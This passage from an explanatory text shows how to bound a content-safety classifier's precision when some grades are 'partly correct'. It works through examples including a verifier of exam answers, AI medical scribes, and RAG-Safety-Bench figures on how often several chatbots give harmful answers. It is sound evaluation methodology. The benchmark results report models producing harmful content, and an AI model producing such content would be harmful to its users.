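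If a team sets a required level of precision, the classifier passes when the lower bound reaches that level and fails when the upper bound falls short of it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the team can work out what would settle it. Precision is *c*/*n* + *r* × *p*/*n*, where *r* is the share of partly correct flags that are right. Setting this equal to the required level *T* and solving for *r* gives the break-even share:

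$$r^* = \frac{Tn - c}{p}$$

To meet a required precision of 80 percent, the team needs 160 right flags out of 200. It already has 150, so at least 10 of the 30 partly correct flags must be right, which makes the break-even share one third.

| Required level | Partly correct flags that must be right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | None | Pass |
| 80 percent | 10 of 30 | Undecided |
| 85 percent | 20 of 30 | Undecided |
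| 95 percent | 40, but there are only 30 | Fail |

The classifier only narrowly passes the 70 percent threshold, because sampling error puts the lower end of the 95 percent interval at almost exactly 70 percent.

A range settles a safety decision if it lies entirely above or below the required precision, however wide it is. If the requirement is 80 percent, a classifier with 60 correct, 80 partly correct and 60 incorrect flags fails, because its range is 30 to 70 percent. That range is 40 points wide. A classifier with 158 correct, 4 partly correct and 38 incorrect flags has a range of only 79 to 81 percent, but the decision remains open because the range includes 80 percent.

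The break-even share also gives people a specific question to debate, which is whether enough of the 30 flags are right. If the product manager thinks nearly all of them are and the safety lead thinks about half are, they disagree about precision but agree that the classifier meets the 80 percent level.

#### How many cases to settle

The team can stop settling cases once it has found 10 right flags, which is enough to pass, or 21 wrong ones, since at most nine could then be right. If 20 of the 30 are really right and the team takes them in random order, it will settle about 15 on average. If only five are right, it will settle about 25. A required level closer to one of the bounds can take much less work. For example, if the required level were 76 percent, two right flags would be enough to pass.

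Knowing why graders chose "partly correct" can shorten the work further. In the earlier example, 18 of the 30 flags concerned quoted slurs and 12 concerned missing photos. Regrading all 200 flags gave a range of 70 to 76 percent under one rule about slurs and 87 to 93 percent under the other, so either rule settles whether precision meets the 80 percent threshold, even if nobody finds the photos. If the team looked for the photos first, it could find all 12 and still be undecided, because if eight of those flags were right, the range would be 79 to 88 percent.

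Whether the classifier launches would then depend on the ruling on slurs, which is one more reason to have someone who hasn't seen the verdicts make that ruling.

#### Strict and favourable counts in Theoria

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) report both ends of a range for the precision of software of the same name, which checks an AI model's answers to expert-level exam questions. The software rewrites each solution as a series of small steps, certifies the answer if every step holds up, and otherwise declines it. Precision is the share of certified answers that are right.

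Theoria certified 105 of 185 answers. Two language models graded them, and 96 matched the official answer key. The other nine differed from it in ways the graders considered defensible, for example because the question was ambiguous. Precision was 91.4 percent if those nine count as wrong and 100 percent if they count as correct.

If we leave sampling error aside, a customer who needs 90 percent precision can ignore the nine disputed answers. For 95 percent, at least 100 of the 105 answers must be right, including at least four of the nine. Saldivar and Slivinski gave those nine to a panel of four AI judges, which sided with Theoria on two, sided with the answer key on one, and found six ambiguous. If we accept these verdicts, between 98 and 104 answers are right, or 93.3 to 99.0 percent. Reaching 95 percent then requires at least two of the six ambiguous answers to be right.

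No person graded the disputed answers. The panel didn't re-examine the 96 answers that matched the key, so its review could raise the strict count but not lower it, as in Lim and Neo's check of coding agents.

#### An interval of zero width

Sometimes graders never use the middle answer. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a medical consultation. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had language models search the resulting 565 notes for errors. The search produced 5,898 candidate errors. Two models from different companies tried to refute each one, with a third model breaking ties, and 618 candidates survived.

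Clinicians checked samples of those 618 findings using the full note and transcript, and could answer "genuine", "not genuine" or "cannot judge" for each. A physician who co-authored the study judged 20 of 21 genuine, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 genuine. Neither ever answered "cannot judge", so the strict and lenient counts give the same precision within each sample, 95 percent for the physician's and 100 percent for the independent clinician's.

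With such small samples, however, the 95 percent intervals run from 77 to 99 percent and from 76 to 100 percent, so neither sample would show that precision is at least 80 percent. Because no partly correct cases remain to settle, the remedy is to grade more findings. By the same method, 16 genuine verdicts out of 16 would have been enough.

Graders who accept almost everything can also produce an interval of zero width. Fox and colleagues mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but did not confirm, and didn't tell the clinicians which they were. The clinicians judged all 13 genuine. In total, the physician accepted 29 of 30 items and the independent clinician accepted all 16. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't show whether the findings were accurate or the clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check.

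An earlier check did produce middle answers. The physician reviewed ten candidate omissions that the models had refused, judged eight of the refusals fair, and couldn't judge the other two. So between 80 and 100 percent of those ten refusals were fair, but we can't extend that range to the other refusals because Fox and colleagues deliberately chose many doubtful cases. Eight of the ten items showed only part of the note, and in one comment the physician gave that as the reason for not judging. When graders often answer "cannot judge", it is worth checking what the form shows them before asking for more verdicts.

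### Which end is cautious

Whether the strict count is the conservative one depends on what people are worried about. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies and the classifier flags 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000. If precision is between 75 and 90 percent, then 3,750 to 4,500 of those flags are correct and 500 to 1,250 are incorrect.

| | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies among the flags | 3,750 | 4,500 |
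| False alarms | 1,250 | 500 |

A team worried about blocking innocent replies should use the lower bound on precision and plan for 1,250 false alarms, while a team estimating how much harm its chatbot caused should use the upper bound and plan for 4,500 harmful replies. Multiplying the flag rate by the strict precision, which is the lower figure, may look modest, but a company that did so would report that 0.375 percent of replies were harmful when the flagged replies alone could account for 0.45 percent.

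The scribe study shows how much a grader's instructions can change the result. Fox and colleagues had the harsher of their two models review 1,295 candidate errors under two different instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and it confirmed 9.3 percent. Under the lenient instruction, it was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something minor, and it confirmed 79.0 percent. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent.

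The scribes look better under the strict review. If a hospital rejected any product with errors in more than half of its notes, the scribes as a group would pass under the strict instruction and fail under the lenient one. Fox and colleagues don't regard either figure as the true rate. They recommend that buyers ask which standard an error rate is based on, and that question matters just as much for a classifier's precision.

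#### Harm that was never flagged

Neither end of the range limits the number of harmful replies among the 995,000 unflagged ones. If one in a thousand of those is harmful, the total rises by 995. If one in a hundred is, it rises by 9,950, more than twice the number of harmful replies among the flagged ones. If nobody has graded any unflagged replies, the total could be anywhere from 3,750 to 999,500, based on the verdicts alone.

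Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not been tested. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) treats the infections of untested people as missing data. It assumes that untested people were infected at a lower rate than tested people, who mostly had symptoms or had been close to someone infected, and it limits how often the swab tests could be wrong. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports the resulting bounds for Illinois on April 24, 2020, when between 0.4 and 52.5 percent of the population had been infected.

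The equivalent assumption for the chatbot is that unflagged replies are harmful no more often than flagged ones. Nearly everyone would accept this, but it still allows up to 90 percent of all replies to be harmful. Grading a random sample of unflagged replies would be far more informative. If graders checked 3,000 and correctly found none harmful, the team could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1,000 of the remaining unflagged replies were harmful.

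### Comparing two classifiers

Bounds can often show which of two classifiers is better even when their ranges overlap. For example, classifiers A and B might each flag 100 outputs from the same traffic, with 80 in common.

| Flags | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 shared by A and B | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 from A only | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 from B only | 10 | 2 | 8 |

A's precision is between 78 and 94 percent, and B's is between 70 and 87 percent. A could be anywhere from nine points worse than B (78 versus 87) to 24 points better (94 versus 70).

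However, those extremes require the 15 shared partly correct flags to be right for one classifier and wrong for the other. They are the same labels on the same outputs, so any ruling must apply to both classifiers. The shared flags add the same amount to both precision figures and cancel when we subtract. Among the remaining flags, A has 18 or 19 right and B has 10 to 12, so A leads by six to nine points. Sampling error in the lead is also fairly small, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

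The shared flags cancel completely only when both classifiers raise the same number of flags. Suppose B flags 120 outputs, and the 40 that A doesn't flag are 20 correct, 4 partly correct and 16 incorrect. A shared correct flag now adds one percentage point to A's precision but only five sixths of a point to B's. A's lead is between 8 and 15 points, and the 15 shared partly correct flags account for 2.5 points of that range's width.

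#### Rankings by F1

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied this problem for F1. To compare two classifiers by accuracy, the share of all items they label correctly, a team needs to grade only the items on which they disagree. When the classifiers agree on an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. F1 is more complicated because its denominator includes the number of items each classifier flags.

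If both classifiers flag the same number of items, grading the items they disagree on is still enough to rank them by F1. Classifiers A and B each flag 100 items, so A also has the higher F1, however many harmful outputs the traffic contains. That number affects only the size of A's lead, which would be four to six points if there were 200 harmful outputs. If the classifiers flag different numbers of items, the ranking can depend on items they labelled the same way.

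The study compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on 36 test sets of 500 items each, covering subjects such as diabetes, malware and network attacks. In the 28 sets held back from the pilot, the researchers graded every item on which a pair disagreed, then checked which rankings remained possible. For about 21 percent of pairs, either classifier could still have been ahead by at least one point of F1. Knowing the total number of positives in the test set reduced that share to about 11 percent.

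For 79 percent of pairs, applying the same possible labels to both classifiers was enough to pick one guaranteed to be within one point of the better one. Comparing their separate ranges was enough for only 7 percent.

Accepting a loss of up to one point also reduced the number of labels needed. Using their best order for grading items, the researchers needed an average of 75 labels per test set, compared with 121 to determine the exact ranking. The rule picked the worse classifier in about 5 percent of the simulated audits, but never exceeded the allowed one-point loss. These results assume that every supplied label is correct, so a team whose graders sometimes answer "partly correct" would be left with more undecided pairs.

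#### When 42 percent of the answers are "partial"

Some comparisons can be settled even when a very large share of the grades are "partly correct." *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether chatbots give harmful answers when given a document that contains them. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, judged whether each document answered its question. It answered "yes" for 200 of the 346 questions and "partial" for the other 146, or 42 percent.

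The share of documents that answer their question is therefore between 58 and 100 percent. The researchers had already removed every question for which the judge said "no", so the upper figure, from the lenient count, had to be 100 percent however well they matched documents to questions.

The partial documents could still affect comparisons between chatbots, but they can't explain the whole gap between Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged that Ministral gave the expected harmful answer to 90.7 percent of the 346 questions, or about 314, and Llama to 41.3 percent, or about 143. Even if Ministral did so on all 146 questions with partial documents, it must also have done so on at least 168 of the 200 with full documents, or 84 percent. Llama can have done so on at most 143 of those 200, or 71.5 percent.

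Qwen-2.5-7B gave the harmful answer to about 287 questions, far more than Llama. But the same calculation shows only that it answered at least 141 of the 200 questions with full documents, or 70.5 percent, so Llama could have answered slightly more of them. That seems unlikely, because Llama would have had to refuse every question with a partial document. Separate scores for the two groups of questions would show which model answered more in each.

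Comparisons also need the same counting rule on both sides. Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria against two language models that simply rated their confidence in each answer. On the strict count, Theoria got 96 of 105 right and the other two got 97 and 98. The results table also includes a favourable figure of 100 percent for Theoria but none for the others, whose disputed answers might be defensible too. Saldivar and Slivinski say that precision alone doesn't justify using Theoria over the simpler method.

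### Choosing before the cases are settled

A team may have to act while the result is undecided. For decisions under uncertainty, Manski first discards any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. He says there is no optimal way to choose among the rest, only various reasonable ways.

Suppose the team is deciding whether to block flagged replies automatically. It scores correctly blocking a harmful reply as +1 and wrongly blocking a harmless one as −4. Blocking then breaks even at 80 percent precision, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4, and this is one way to justify requiring 80 percent. The average score per blocked reply is −0.25 at 75 percent precision and +0.50 at 90 percent.

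Someone willing to assign probabilities to the unknown share could choose the option with the best expected result. The product manager, who expects nearly all of the 30 flags to be right, would block, while someone who expected only six to be right would not. A cautious team could instead use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. That team would not block, because doing nothing can't leave it worse off than it is now.

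Manski has mostly used a third rule, minimax regret. Regret is how much worse an option's result is than that of the best option available in the same circumstances. If precision is really 90 percent, a team that doesn't block gives up a gain of 0.50 per flag, so its regret is 0.50 per flag. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret at 75 percent precision | Regret at 90 percent precision | Largest regret |
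|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Don't block | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Block a random two thirds of flagged replies | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With only the first two options, minimax regret favours blocking. In a choice like this, applying the rule means checking whether the midpoint of the range, here 82.5 percent, is above the required level. The midpoint matters because the possible loss from each mistake grows with the distance between the required level and the bound, not because it is a best guess at precision.

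The third option does better still. The fraction to block is one minus the break-even share, so a break-even share of one third means blocking two thirds. Manski recommends this kind of diversification for public policy, partly because randomly assigning places or people to different policies shows which works better. It is less attractive for a chatbot because two users could get different treatment for identical replies. The experiment would also show only the effects of blocking replies, not whether the rubric should allow quoted slurs.

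Waiting may be better than any of these. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) proposes a similar rule for classifying individual people when a statistical model gives only a range for each person's score. If the whole range lies on one side of the cutoff, the rule classifies the person. Otherwise it leaves the person unclassified, perhaps while someone looks for more information, or decides at random. Leaving the person unclassified satisfies minimax regret only if it is a real option and its largest regret is no greater than that of either classification.

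Suppose the audit team settles the partly correct cases before launch, at a loss equivalent to 0.10 per flag, and then makes the right decision. The regret is 0.10 whatever the true precision, which is lower than for any option in the table. If the loss from waiting were 0.30, for instance because harmful replies kept reaching users, the team would do better to start blocking.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that many rules can satisfy minimax regret equally well when decisions also depend on sample data. Small changes to the criterion can also change the best rule. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, which puts more weight on large mistakes, and finds that the best rule is then always to split, however narrow the range. A team should write down its criterion and costs before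 seeing the verdicts, because afterward it can probably find a criterion that supports what it already wanted to do.

### When harm is rarer in deployment

Precision depends on how common harm is as well as on the classifier, so a team that audits flags in one product can't assume the same range will hold in another.

On the strict count, 150 of the 200 flags are right and 50 are wrong. Suppose the company moves the classifier to a homework helper, where harmful replies are half as common relative to harmless ones. If the classifier still catches the same share of harmful replies and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, it will raise 75 right flags for every 50 wrong ones, and its precision will be 60 percent. On the lenient count, 180 right flags and 20 wrong ones become 90 and 20, for a precision of 82 percent.

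| Harmful replies relative to harmless ones | Range for precision | Result at a required level of 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as common as in the audit | 86 to 95 percent | Pass |
| The same | 75 to 90 percent | Pass |
| Half as common | 60 to 82 percent | Undecided |
| One tenth as common | 23 to 47 percent | Fail |

Medical tests work the same way. Let *a* be a test's sensitivity, *b* its specificity and *π* the share of people who have the disease, called the base rate or prevalence. By Bayes' theorem,

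$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)}$$

During the pandemic, companies sold antibody tests meant to show whether someone had already had COVID-19. To estimate how often a positive result was right, the US Food and Drug Administration assumed that 5 percent of the population had been infected, while admitting that it didn't know the real figure. Manski replaced that assumption with a range of possible infection rates. For the tests the agency had authorized, the resulting bounds were narrow for the share of negative results that were right, but wide for the share of positive results that were right.

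If 5 percent of people have been infected, 49 percent of positive results from a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity are right. Over the range for Illinois, from 0.4 to 52.5 percent infected, that share could be anywhere from 7 to 95 percent, while the share of negative results that are right stays between about 90 and 100 percent. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* (Brownstein and Chen, 2021) likewise reports that the proportion of positive results that are false could range from 3 to 88 percent between places with different infection rates.

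Manski's calculation treated sensitivity and specificity as known, although he noted that it could use bounds on them instead. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives such bounds for a new test that was measured against another test that is sometimes wrong. A safety team has a similar problem if it measured its classifier on examples that graders couldn't fully settle.

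When harm is rare, a small uncertainty about specificity creates a large uncertainty about precision. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful replies in a product where 1 percent of replies are harmful. Its precision is 48 percent if its specificity is 99 percent, but only 31 percent if its specificity is 98 percent. If graders couldn't agree on 1 percent of the harmless-looking test examples, that alone could leave the precision anywhere between 31 and 48 percent.

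Sensitivity and specificity may also change between products. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* notes that a test may detect a disease more reliably in people with severe symptoms. Similarly, a classifier may catch blatant requests for dangerous advice more reliably than the subtler ones that come up in a homework helper. If so, the table above would be too optimistic.

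Manski explains that medical researchers rely on these conversions because it is often difficult to find out who is really ill, and they would have to find that out for a representative sample to estimate precision directly. But a safety team can usually read the replies its classifier flags. By grading 200 fresh flags from the homework helper, it could bound the classifier's precision on that product without assuming anything about the base rate.
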